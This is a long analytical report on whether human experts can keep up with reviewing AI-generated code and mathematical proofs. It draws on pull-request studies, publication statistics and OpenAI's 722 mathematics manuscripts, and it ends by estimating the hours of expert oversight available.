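Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted AI to double each engineer's output. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

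| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its early-2025 level. Some of that increase may have had other causes than AI, because developers chose when to start using it and other things changed at the company. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Some of their other methods gave much smaller estimates. They treat their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company had unusually good conditions, including no limit on spending for AI tools.

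The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold but its number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on only about three a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

If the shares in the table apply to the same periods as the totals, reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 21 / 39), even though the share they commented on fell. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 / 11). Careful review grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and nearly all the extra output exceeded what they could examine.

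He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but that measure would not reveal unnoticed security flaws or code that will be hard to change in two years.

At this company, AI-written code took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance, although it needed no more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. The two results differ on the number of rounds, but neither suggests that an expert can review AI-written code in less time.

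Public projects have similar gaps in review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of pull requests written by AI agents in popular repositories. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody read is probably lower.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. For developers running many AI agents, the rate was below 30%. But the rate for the same kind of developer was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI cannot explain the whole gap between the two groups.

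### What tests and AI reviewers can replace

A software test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Once someone has written it, a computer can repeat it after every change with almost no effort. Other programs check for common mistakes without running the code, or feed it many random inputs to try to make it crash. Together, these tools can catch many errors that a human reviewer would otherwise have to find.

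Software tests check only what somebody wrote them to check. Suppose an encryption library compares a secret key with a guess, one character at a time, and stops at the first mismatch. It always gives the right answer, so an ordinary test passes. But a guess with more correct characters at the start takes slightly longer to reject, and an attacker who measures the delay could work out the key. A cryptography specialist would look for this problem, while a general developer might not know it exists.

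Tests can also repeat the author's misunderstanding. If an AI system wrongly assumes that a payment service should retry every failed transfer, it may write both the code and a test that expects the retry. The test will pass even if customers pay twice. Formal proof can cover every possible input but has the same weakness.

Kicinski reports that fewer than 10% of kernel networking changes add a test to the project's own collection. AI has reviewed every submission since the 7.0 cycle, and he says it finds many real problems, especially in error-handling code. He estimates that roughly 13% of its reviews are completely wrong or not worth reporting. That false-alarm rate doesn't measure how many serious errors the AI misses. Repeating a review can produce different objections, which suggests that a single pass misses some problems. Maintainers try to screen the AI's reviews before passing them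 on, which takes up some of the time it saves.

Automation can catch most flaws without much reducing the amount experts have to read. Suppose AI systems write 1,000 changes, 100 of which contain a serious flaw, and tests catch 80 of those. An expert looking for the other 20 still has to read 920 changes, only 8% fewer than without the tests.

Sending experts only the riskiest changes would save more of their time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13% used it to decide which pull requests deserved most attention. The survey did not support the idea that AI review solves the problem of having too much code to review, though teams with more code to review may have been more likely to adopt it.

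If a tool selected 92 of the 920 changes and those contained 15 of the 20 flaws, an expert who read only the selected changes would do a tenth of the reading but miss five flaws. Whether that is acceptable depends on the software. Five flaws in a company's holiday calendar might be tolerable, but one in an encryption library could expose millions of people. The team would also need experts to read a random sample of the changes the tool did not select, to estimate how many flaws it missed.

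## How few people do most of the research

A small share of researchers write a large share of papers, just as a small share of people sign off on a large share of Linux kernel changes. An analyst could therefore limit the judging pool to a field's most productive researchers. That would make the pool ten or a hundred times smaller, but it makes sense only if the people who publish most are also the best judges.

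### Lotka's law

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka proposed that the number of authors with k papers falls as 1/k². For every 100 authors with one paper, there would be 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. Dividing each term by the sum of all the terms turns these numbers into shares:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.645

share with one paper = 1 / 1.645 = 61%

The terms for one to nine papers add up to 1.540, which leaves the authors with more:

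share with ten or more papers = (1.645 − 1.540) / 1.645 = 6.4%

By the same calculation, an author would need about seven papers to be in the top 10% and about 61 to be in the top 1%.

Mathematicians in Agustín-Aquino's random sample of MathSciNet profiles have written far more than this:

| | Lotka's law | Whole sample | Started in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with one paper | 61% | 32% | 30–40% |
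| Median number of papers | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Authors with ten or more papers | 6.4% | 20–30% | About 20% |
| Papers needed for the top tenth | 7 | 29 | 18 |

The ranges come from the deciles he reports. The sample probably missed some newcomers, but even in the full zbMATH Open index, 44% of authors have only one paper, well below 61%.

A smaller exponent would fit the first row. If the number of authors fell as 1/k^1.4, 32% would have one paper. But 21% would have 29 or more, twice the share in the sample, so no single exponent fits both ends of the distribution. Other curves may fit better. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the output of 26,876 Brazilian researchers follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of papers follows a bell curve. The study included only researchers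 who held a competitive fellowship and had at least ten papers, so its result does not describe occasional authors.

Long careers explain part of the gap between Lotka's law and the sample. Someone who had one paper at 28 may have 30 papers by retirement. But authors who started in 2000 or later have had at most about 25 years to publish, and they also exceed Lotka's predictions in every row.

Coauthorship raises the counts further. The average author in the sample has 8.5 coauthors, compared with 2.9 in Grossman's 2005 survey. If credit were shared equally, a mathematician with 29 papers averaging 2.2 authors each, as is typical in number theory, would have about 13 papers' worth of work. With four authors per paper, as in optimisation, the total would be about seven.

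Lotka's law fits some small fields better. *Scientometric Analysis of the German IR Community within TREC & CLEF* (2025) estimated an exponent close to 2 for German researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems. On a single topic, the share of one-paper authors can exceed the 61% that the law predicts. It was 69% in *A bibliographic view on recurrence plots and recurrence quantification analyses* (2025), which covers a method for finding repeated patterns in data. Many of those authors may have written dozens of papers on other subjects.

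### People who publish every year

Ioannidis and colleagues measured concentration by how regularly the authors in Scopus published from 1996 to 2011. The number who qualify changes quickly with the number of papers required:

| Papers required | Authors | Share of all profiles |
|---|---|---|
| One in every two-year period | 465,181 | 3.1% |
| One every year | 150,608 | 1.0% |
| Two every year | 68,221 | 0.45% |
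| Three every year | 37,953 | 0.25% |
| Five every year | 15,464 | 0.10% |
| Ten every year | 3,269 | 0.02% |

The 150,608 people who published every year wrote or co-wrote 41.7% of the 25.8 million items published in the period. They also wrote or co-wrote 87.1% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations (2,778 of 3,190).

A paper by one of these scientists and nine students counts in full towards the 41.7%, so the figures do not mean that 1% of scientists wrote 42% of the literature. Ioannidis suggests that many of the 1% may lead laboratories and receive credit for projects they manage, according to Physics Today's *Fewer than 1% of scientists publish yearly*.

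Continuous publishing is also more common among established researchers than the overall rate of 1%. Of all the profiles, 58.2% had papers in only one year. About 1.24 million had papers in at least eight of the 16 years, and the 150,608 continuous publishers are 12% of those. Many of the others must have started after 1996 or stopped before 2011.

Gaps in publishing can be unusual among scientists with long careers. *Survivors in science* (2025) examined scientists who had been publishing for 21 to 24 years and found that about 90% of the physicists had published every year, as had 85% of the women and 88% of the men in chemistry. Long careers are much less common in those fields than careers without gaps.

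A year without a publication is weak evidence that someone's work is poor. Ioannidis and colleagues found 73,145 authors who had missed exactly one year. Among authors with fewer than 50 papers over the period, those who missed one year had about the same citation record as those who missed none. Requiring publication every year would also exclude many industrial experts, since companies employed only 1.5% of the authors who met that standard but 6.5% of the rest.

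### Newer measures of concentration

Research on Polish scientists measures this more directly because it ranks them by output. The top 10% produced about half of the country's publications and the top 1% about a tenth, and these shares stayed the same for three decades. Kwiek and Roszka's *Top performers and top journals* (2026) reports these figures from their earlier work, along with a similar 50% share for the top 10% across 11 European systems.

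Lotka's law predicts a similar share of authorships for the top tenth of authors but too large a share for the very top. If nobody had more than 100 papers, the law would give the top tenth 55% of all authorships and the top hundredth 19%. A higher maximum would raise both shares.

Concentration also differs between fields. *Coauthorship and Citation Networks for Statisticians* (2014) found that the top tenth of statisticians contributed 41% of papers. It reported a Gini coefficient of 0.51 for statistics and 0.70 for physics. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same number of papers and approaches 1 when one person has them all. A cut-off that captures half the papers in one field may therefore capture much less in another.

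The number of extremely productive authors has grown quickly. In *Evolving patterns of extremely productive publishing behavior across science*, Ioannidis, Collins and Baas counted authors who published more than 60 full papers in a single year, or about one every six days. They found 12,624 in physics and 3,191 in all other fields between 2000 and 2022. The number has almost quadrupled since an analysis in 2018, according to The Publication Plan's *Rise in extremely productive authors sparks concern* (2024). This growth is compatible with the stable Polish shares because so few people publish at that rate.

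### Setting a cut-off for the top tier

A smooth distribution has no natural break between the top tier and everyone else. Studies have put the line anywhere from the upper 20% to the upper 1%, as *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (2024) shows. The table applies three cut-offs to the central estimates for mathematics:

| Cut-off | All 750,000 author profiles | 188,000 active authors | 62,000 active research mathematicians |
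|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 75,000 | 18,800 | 6,200 |
| Top 1% | 7,500 | 1,900 | 620 |
| Top 0.1% | 750 | 190 | 62 |

All of these headcounts are modelled, and the choice of percentage is an assumption. The group the percentage applies to matters just as much. The top 1% of all profiles contains more people than the top 10% of active research mathematicians, although many in the first group have died, retired or work in applied areas. There may be 23,000 to 117,000 active research mathematicians, so the top 1% could be 230 to 1,170 people.

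After choosing the group, an analyst must rank its members. Career totals favour older people, and Frota and colleagues found that inequality in output grows with career age, so papers from the past five years are a better basis. Using several years of papers is also safer than using one. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) followed researchers after they had published highly cited papers. It recommends focusing on those who did so in more than one year if the data will inform funding decisions.

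The analyst can then find the number of papers that separates the chosen share from the rest. In four medical specialties, 99% of authors had fewer than 20 publications between 2008 and 2012 (Wager, Singhvi and Kleinert, 2015, *Too much of a good thing?*), so the cut-off for the top 1% was about 20 papers in five years. A mathematician publishing at the average rate in Grossman's data, one paper every two years, would need 40 years to write that many, so the two fields should have different cut-offs.

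Small samples can't give reliable estimates of these cut-offs. Agustín-Aquino's sample of 401 profiles includes only four people in the top 1%, and even the cut-off for the top 5% could be anywhere from 40 to 99 papers.

### What a long publication list shows

Someone with many papers has probably read widely and seen many arguments fail, which should help in judging new work. But a paper count does not show what each author contributed. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013) found that a significant share of the most productive authors in physics belonged to large collaborations. Dividing the credit for each paper equally among its coauthors reduces the effect of large collaborations on the count, but it gives a student who did most of the work the same credit as a supervisor who read one draft.

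Frota and colleagues found that researchers with 1% more papers had on average 1.3% more coauthors. They argue that this is more because publishing a lot attracts collaborators than because having collaborators raises output. If so, it would be wrong to dismiss productive researchers as people who merely joined large teams. The evidence is indirect, because the analysis uses career totals and does not track whether the papers or the coauthors came first. It is also inconclusive outside the sciences and engineering.

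Citation counts have similar problems. Extremely productive authors make up 44% of the 10,000 scientists with the most raw citations, according to The Publication Plan. Hulek and Teschke, writing for the European Mathematical Society, compared mathematicians on Clarivate's 2022 list of highly cited researchers with winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. By their figures, 29% of citations to the mathematicians on Clarivate's list came from those mathematicians or their direct coauthors, compared with 9% for the medallists. A ranking by citations could therefore select close collaborators who would be poor independent judges of each other's work.

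### Do productive researchers review better?

Journal editors interviewed for *Journal editors’ perspectives on the roles and tasks of peer reviewers* agreed that reviewers should have published research but disagreed about how to define expertise. Some looked for a long record in prestigious journals because they believed authors learn to review from the reports they receive on their own papers.

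At a leading journal of emergency medicine, neither academic rank nor having led a funded project predicted a better peer review. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, analysed 2,856 reviews by 306 people for the journal. Editors had rated each review from 1 to 5. Reviewers less than ten years past their training did somewhat better, as did those at university-run hospitals.

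All the characteristics together barely predicted whether a review was acceptable. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, the statistical model would have picked the acceptable one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Callaham and Tercier summarise earlier studies of reviewers' publication records, though they did not count papers themselves. One study of 201 reviewers in internal medicine found that prolific authors did not write better reviews. Another, at the medical journal *BMJ*, found no link between publication experience and review quality. In a third, reviewers with high rank and a reputation as leaders wrote good reviews least often and refused to review most often.

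These results apply only to people whom editors had already chosen. At the emergency medicine journal, editors matched reviewers to topics and stopped using those who regularly did poor work. Among such reviewers, having more papers or a higher rank may add little, but someone who has never done research could be a much worse reviewer. Editors also give higher ratings to thorough and useful reports, but a thorough reviewer can still miss a fatal error.

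In *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review*, Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) studied a 2023 computational neuroscience conference where authors scored each other's abstracts, with about nine reviews per abstract. The researchers rated people as authors by the average score of their own abstracts, and as reviewers by how closely their scores matched the averages for the abstracts they reviewed.

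Across 539 people, the correlation between their ratings as authors and as reviewers was −0.023, which is indistinguishable from zero. Authors with middling scores were the best reviewers. Giving more weight to reviewers who had been accurate on other abstracts reduced the error in estimates of an abstract's quality by about 16%, but favoring reviewers whose own abstracts had scored well did not improve the estimates.

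This test measured the quality of one submission rather than the number of papers. It also defined good reviewers as those who agree with the average, which is a poor fit for frontier-level work because a specialist who alone notices that a method cannot work would count as a bad reviewer. Short abstracts also give such a specialist little chance to find an error.

None of these studies tested whether people could tell a correct new result from a false one. Highly productive researchers may be better at this, particularly at recognising that a result is already known. Until someone measures it, there is little reason to exclude active researchers from a judging pool because they publish less than the top 1%.

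Paper counts are more useful for setting a minimum, such as the three papers used to define an active research mathematician. An evaluator can then rank people by how well they judge. Callaham and Tercier recommend that all but the smallest journals rate every review, because they found no reliable way to predict who would review well. An AI developer could likewise record how well each specialist judges work with known errors.

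## How specialisation divides a field into small judging pools

A long publication list is weak evidence that someone reviews well, but recent work on the topic under review should count for more. A number theorist with 200 papers on whole-number equations may never have used the methods in a new proof about the spacing of prime numbers. The pool of suitable judges for a result can therefore be far smaller than the top 1% of its field.

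### From number theory to one problem

In Agustín-Aquino's sample of 401 authors, 7 (1.75%) worked mainly in number theory. That share implies 9,000 to 11,000 number theorists since 1940, based on his two estimates of the total number of authors, 521,000 and 617,000. Because the sample included only seven number theorists, the 95% interval for their share is roughly 0.7% to 3.6%, or 4,000 to 22,000 people if the total is 617,000.

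Many of them have died or stopped publishing. Applying the same share to the central estimate of 188,000 active authors gives about 3,300 active number theorists.

The Mathematics Subject Classification splits number theory into about twenty sections. One covers zeta functions, which carry information about how the primes are spaced, and a narrower code within it covers the zeros that the Riemann hypothesis describes. OpenAI's October release includes a claimed result about those zeros that thezvi calls a major breakthrough. The table estimates how many people work on a problem area of about that size:

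| Step | Low | Central | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active authors in all areas | 188,000 | 188,000 | 188,000 | Modelled |
| Share in number theory | 0.7% | 1.75% | 3.6% | Measured (sample) |
| **Active number theorists** | 1,300 | 3,300 | 6,800 | Modelled |
| Share of those in one section | 3% | 5% | 10% | Assumed |
| Share of the section in one problem area | 10% | 25% | 50% | Assumed |
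| **Judging pool** | 4 | 41 | 340 | Modelled |

The 5% is simply one-twentieth, but sections differ in size and many people work in several, so the true share could easily be double that. In the outer columns every share is at its extreme, which is unlikely, but even a much narrower range would be of little use to an editor looking for a referee.

Counting names works better at this scale. An analyst can search MathSciNet or zbMATH Open for papers from the past five years with the relevant subject code, keep anyone who wrote at least two, and check each profile by hand. This search misses people when a proof borrows methods from another area, so the analyst should also add those who wrote the recent papers the proof depends on.

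The reference lists in OpenAI's manuscripts already include many of those names. According to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, the AI engineer Will DePue counted the citations and found that Osamu Fujino, an algebraic geometer at Kyoto University, was cited most, 120 times across 37 papers. Fujino is an obvious candidate to judge those papers, but judging all 37 would take him more than a year and a half at ten working days each, which is about how long Constantin Kogler and a colleague took on one of Astra's proofs.

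### How experts do outside their own field

Test results support counting specialists by topic. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a PhD in a question's field answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes that they later recognised. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

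Each question had four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, the experts, who scored 65%, knew (65 − 25) / 75 = 53% of the answers, and the others knew 12%. So half an hour with web access did little to make up for a lack of training in the field.

The experts missed about a third of the questions in fields where they had advanced training, which suggests that "chemist" or even "organic chemist" is too broad a label for a judge.

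The gap between experts and outsiders is probably larger than it would be on ordinary questions, because the writers earned bonuses for questions that only experts could answer. Judging also differs from answering, since a chemist may fail to find a solution but recognise a good one when somebody explains it. Half an hour is also far less than a referee would spend on a paper.

### Kepler and abc

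Thomas Hales submitted his proof of the Kepler conjecture to *Annals of Mathematics* in 1998. Twelve referees, led by the Hungarian mathematician Gábor Fejes Tóth, worked on it for about four years. They reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations, and an editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005. Assuming each referee spent a tenth of their working time on it, the review took nearly five person-years.

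Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture had even fewer judges. The conjecture links the prime factors of two numbers to those of their sum. In 2012, Mochizuki, who works at Kyoto University, posted four papers totalling more than 500 pages that relied on a theory he had largely developed alone. *Nature* reported in late 2015 that only four mathematicians said they had read the whole proof.

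In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, both experts in closely related mathematics, spent most of a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that a crucial step in the third paper did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood it. His own institute's journal, where he was chief editor, accepted the papers in 2020 and printed them in 2021, though he took no part in the decision. Publication did not persuade most number theorists outside his circle.

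The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture agreed about what they had left unchecked, so more work could settle whether the proof was correct. With Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, qualified people disagreed about a single step after years of work. Many who accepted the proof were Mochizuki's colleagues or had learned the theory from him, while outsiders had little reason to spend months on a theory that might be wrong. An estimate of a judging pool should therefore record who taught the judges, because the opinions of people who learned a theory from its inventor are not independent.

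### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Even a model's developer can misjudge its proofs. In February 2026 OpenAI tried all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge in which leading experts set research questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness in such domains is hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of its attempts were likely correct but withdrew its confidence in another, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

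The release of 6 October was far larger. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), its 722 manuscripts form 372 groups, and each group may contain several proofs of one result or papers that follow from it. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. If every group has one main result, about 156 results have a Lean proof and 216 do not.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error was in one paper, and the other two depended on that paper. A team of judges could save time by first reading the manuscripts that others depend on. One of the withdrawn papers concerned Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds, eight-dimensional geometric objects that very few people worldwide work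 on.

It is unclear who found the mistake. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI told Retraction Watch its own audit had found it, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits experts. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to better citations.

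Together, the withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%). That share depends on how many manuscripts somebody has read closely, a number nobody seems to have published, so it can't be treated as an error rate. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, among the proofs without Lean versions.

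Some qualified readers have given up trying to read the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and would have rejected it as a journal editor. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. If half of a 41-person pool cannot follow a manuscript, only about 20 people are left to judge it.

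Other mathematicians are already using results they cannot vouch for. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, had simplified his work. He did not know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* article.

72news.ru also relays a report that researchers had verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November. The report omits how many researchers checked the proof and how they did it. "Verified" could mean that two colleagues read the proof, that twenty strangers did, or that software checked a formal version, so the report is little help in deciding how far to trust the result.

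OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians before the October release, but the consultation was not a check of the proofs either. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), the group advised on how to publish results and does not endorse testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use.

### What a formal proof leaves to the judge

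In Lean, a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step of a proof. If the kernel accepts them all, nobody has to read hundreds of pages looking for a sign error. Several other tasks remain:

| Question | Does the Lean check answer it? | Who can answer the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Does each step follow? | Yes | – |
| Does the proof rely on extra assumptions? | Partly, because software can list them | Someone who reads Lean and knows which are acceptable |
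| Does the formal statement match the original problem? | No | Someone who reads Lean and knows the field's definitions |
| Does the written paper give the same argument? | No | A specialist in the problem area who reads Lean |
| Is the result new? | No | Someone who knows the literature |
| Can others learn from it or build on it? | No | Specialists in the problem area |

The third question is easy to get wrong. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different in code. A mistaken definition can also make a theorem trivially true, and the kernel will then accept a proof that does not establish the intended result.

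Checking a statement still requires much less specialist knowledge than checking a long proof. Most of the 3,300 active number theorists should know how to state a theorem about the zeros of the zeta function, even if they couldn't follow its proof. Assuming one in twenty can read Lean, about 165 people could check the statement, four times the central estimate of 41 for the full proof. The advantage is smaller in areas where Lean's library lacks the basic definitions, because someone has to write them and someone else has to check them.

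The Navier–Stokes code and paper don't match, which shows why the fourth question matters. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The Lean check may therefore not cover the argument that a mathematician studies in the paper to learn the method.

AI can help check whether a result is new, as GPT-5 did when it found existing solutions to Erdős problems. The mathematician Terence Tao sees such literature searches as AI's most immediate use in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Someone still has to decide whether a theorem from 1970, written in different notation, is the same result.

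Writing formal proofs used to be far too slow to replace referees. In 2003, Hales announced a project to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture, and he and about twenty others finished it in 2014. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI reported taking 88 hours to find a Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. About 10,000 AI agents ran at once during the first 88 hours, so the elapsed time understates the work involved.

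noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, all with formal proofs. Only 42% of the October results had them, but OpenAI plans to add more. If it formalised the rest, the shortage of people who can check long proofs would matter much less, at least for this release, but there would still be a shortage of people who can explain the results.

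### Could neighbouring specialists learn the subfield?

People outside a judging pool can learn its topic. In Agustín-Aquino's sample, about 64% of authors with more than one paper had published in more than one broad area. Some may have relied on coauthors for the second area, but others very likely learned enough to judge work in it.

The abc dispute gives a rough idea of how long experts need to understand work in a neighbouring subject. In the same 2015 *Nature* article, Ivan Fesenko, a number theorist who supported Mochizuki's proof, estimated that such an expert would need about 500 hours, or 60 working days, to understand it. Mochizuki thought a graduate student would need about ten years. His theory was unusually unfamiliar, so an ordinary topic may take less time. But Fesenko wanted others to study the proof, and those who did still disagreed, so his estimate may be too low.

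The next table assumes 60 days to learn a subfield and ten days to judge each proof in it:

| Proofs to judge | Days for a specialist | Days for a neighbour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 70 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 50 | 110 | 2.2 |
| 37 | 370 | 430 | 1.2 |

Learning a subfield to judge one proof is very inefficient, but the learning adds very little time per proof when somebody has dozens to read. If learning took a month (about 20 working days), someone from a neighbouring subfield would need three times as long as a specialist to judge the first proof. If it took a year, they would need about 24 times as long.

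In the central estimate for number theory, about 165 people work in the same section, 41 of them in the problem area. If a quarter of the other 124 each spent 500 hours learning the topic, the pool would grow from 41 to 72. This would take 15,500 hours in total, or between eight and nine years of full-time work. The effort could be worthwhile for zeta functions, where a judge could use the knowledge again, but it would be hard to justify for split abelian eightfolds unless AI systems kept producing results about them.

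OpenAI plans to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes to help mathematicians understand major AI results, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Workshops on Mochizuki's theory in Oxford in 2015 and Kyoto in 2016 did not produce agreement, but his theory lacked the textbooks and several independent teachers that most topics have. Attendees would also have to put their own research aside, and many may prefer proving something themselves to spending three months learning to check a machine's proof.

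## Converting headcounts into hours of oversight

How much AI work a pool of specialists could check depends on its size, how many of its members would help, how much time each could spare from teaching and research, and how long each judgement takes.

### The formula and a worked example

Oversight hours are the hours a year that a judging pool could spend on checking AI work:

oversight hours = pool × share able and willing × hours a week × weeks a year

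Dividing by the time each item needs gives the number of items the pool could judge:

items a year = oversight hours / (hours per judgement × judges per item)

Take the most productive tenth of the 750,000 authors that MathSciNet probably lists. If about half of those 75,000 people are still alive, the pool is roughly 37,000. Suppose that 10% of them would each give four hours a week for 46 weeks:

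37,000 × 10% × 4 × 46 = about 681,000 hours

Number theory has about 1.75% of authors, so 65 people in the field would supply about 11,900 of those hours. If each judgement takes 20 hours and each item needs two judges, they could judge about 300 items a year. The 1.75% comes from a sample and the 750,000 from a model, but every other input is an assumption.

OpenAI's October release had about 216 main results without a Lean proof. Judging them all on these terms would take 8,640 hours, just over 1% of the supply for all of mathematics. But most of that supply comes from people who work in other areas. In the number theory problem area with about 41 people, four would be willing to judge, and together they could manage about 19 items a year.

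### Headcounts and full-time equivalents

The first term in the formula should be a headcount. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which sets the rules for national research statistics, defines a full-time equivalent (FTE) as the hours spent on research and development divided by the hours conventionally worked in the same period. A professor who spends 40% of working time on research is one person in the headcount but 0.4 FTE. If that professor could give four hours a week to AI work, an analyst who multiplied those hours by the FTE count would record only 1.6. UNESCO's researcher counts are in FTEs, so they need converting to headcounts before they go into the formula.

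The result is more useful in full-time equivalents (FTEs). *The Global Burden of Journal Peer Review in the Biomedical Literature* (Kovanis, Porcher and colleagues, 2016) puts a full working year at 1,885 hours, excluding weekends and an average of 25.3 days' holiday. On that basis, the 681,000 hours equal about 361 people working full time, and number theory's share equals about six.

Each volunteer's 184 hours a year is just under 0.1 FTE. The OECD advises statistical offices to check whether anyone below that level contributes enough to count, and to leave those who don't out of both the headcount and FTE totals. A survey that applied a strict 0.1 cut-off to AI oversight would record nobody doing it, even if all 3,700 volunteers gave the full 184 hours.

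### The time experts can spare

Professors at about 150 large American research institutions expected to work 49.9 hours a week and spend 39% of that time on research, according to *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023). *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) uses the same survey and divides the week into roughly 20 hours of research, 7 of fundraising and 24 of other work. Four hours of AI oversight a week would therefore take 8% of their working time, equivalent to a fifth of their research time. Only 3.3% of the 131,672 professors invited completed the survey, and the busiest may have been the least likely to reply.

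Doctors have less research time to give up. Most American doctors who do research spend no more than a tenth of their time on it, or four hours of a 40-hour week. Judging biomedical claims at the assumed rate would take all of that time. Doctors who judge treatment advice could use clinical hours instead, but would then see fewer patients.

Employers also limit paid outside work, and the limits vary widely. The assumed 184 hours is 23 eight-hour days. Ferris State University allows full-time staff 10 or 13 days of consulting a year without loss of pay, depending on their contract, so its professors could not give 23 days. UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual* allows 39 or 48 days, and George Washington University's *One-Day-A-Week Rule Guidance* allows an average of one working day a week during the academic year. The University of Colorado Boulder allows 60 days of 12 hours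 each, or 720 hours, for a twelve-month appointment.

These limits apply to all outside work combined, so a chemist who already advises a drug company has fewer days left for an AI developer. They matter less for unpaid reviewing. In *A billion-dollar donation*, Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) observe that most universities seem to expect academics to review papers as part of their job, though they know of none with an explicit policy on how much time to spend on it.

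### How many would agree

Peer review shows how much checking researchers already do for others. Kovanis and colleagues estimated that about 1.8 million people spent 63.4 million hours reviewing biomedical papers in 2015. The busiest 5% spent 18.9 million of those hours, about 210 each, which is slightly more than the example assumes. But these 90,000 people were only 1.4% to 4.3% of the researchers who could have reviewed, depending on which authors count as potential reviewers.

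By that standard, 10% is optimistic. There is more support for it in economics, where about 10% of researchers spend at least 25 working days a year reviewing, according to Saloni Dattani in *Works in Progress*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Peer review facts of the day* (2022).

The example assumes an average of 18 hours a year per mathematician across the whole pool of 37,000. Biomedical peer review took between 10 and 30 hours per potential reviewer. Mathematicians would therefore have to spend about as much time checking AI work as biomedical researchers spend reviewing papers, presumably on top of the refereeing they already do.

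Journals are also finding reviewers harder to recruit. Silverchair (2026), using data from the ScholarOne submission system, reports that editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations to obtain one review, up from 2.3 in 2018. That is an acceptance rate of about 22% for reviewing a single paper, which is a smaller commitment than four hours every week. *Reviewing manuscripts for scientific journals* cites a rate of about 37% across 19 journals.

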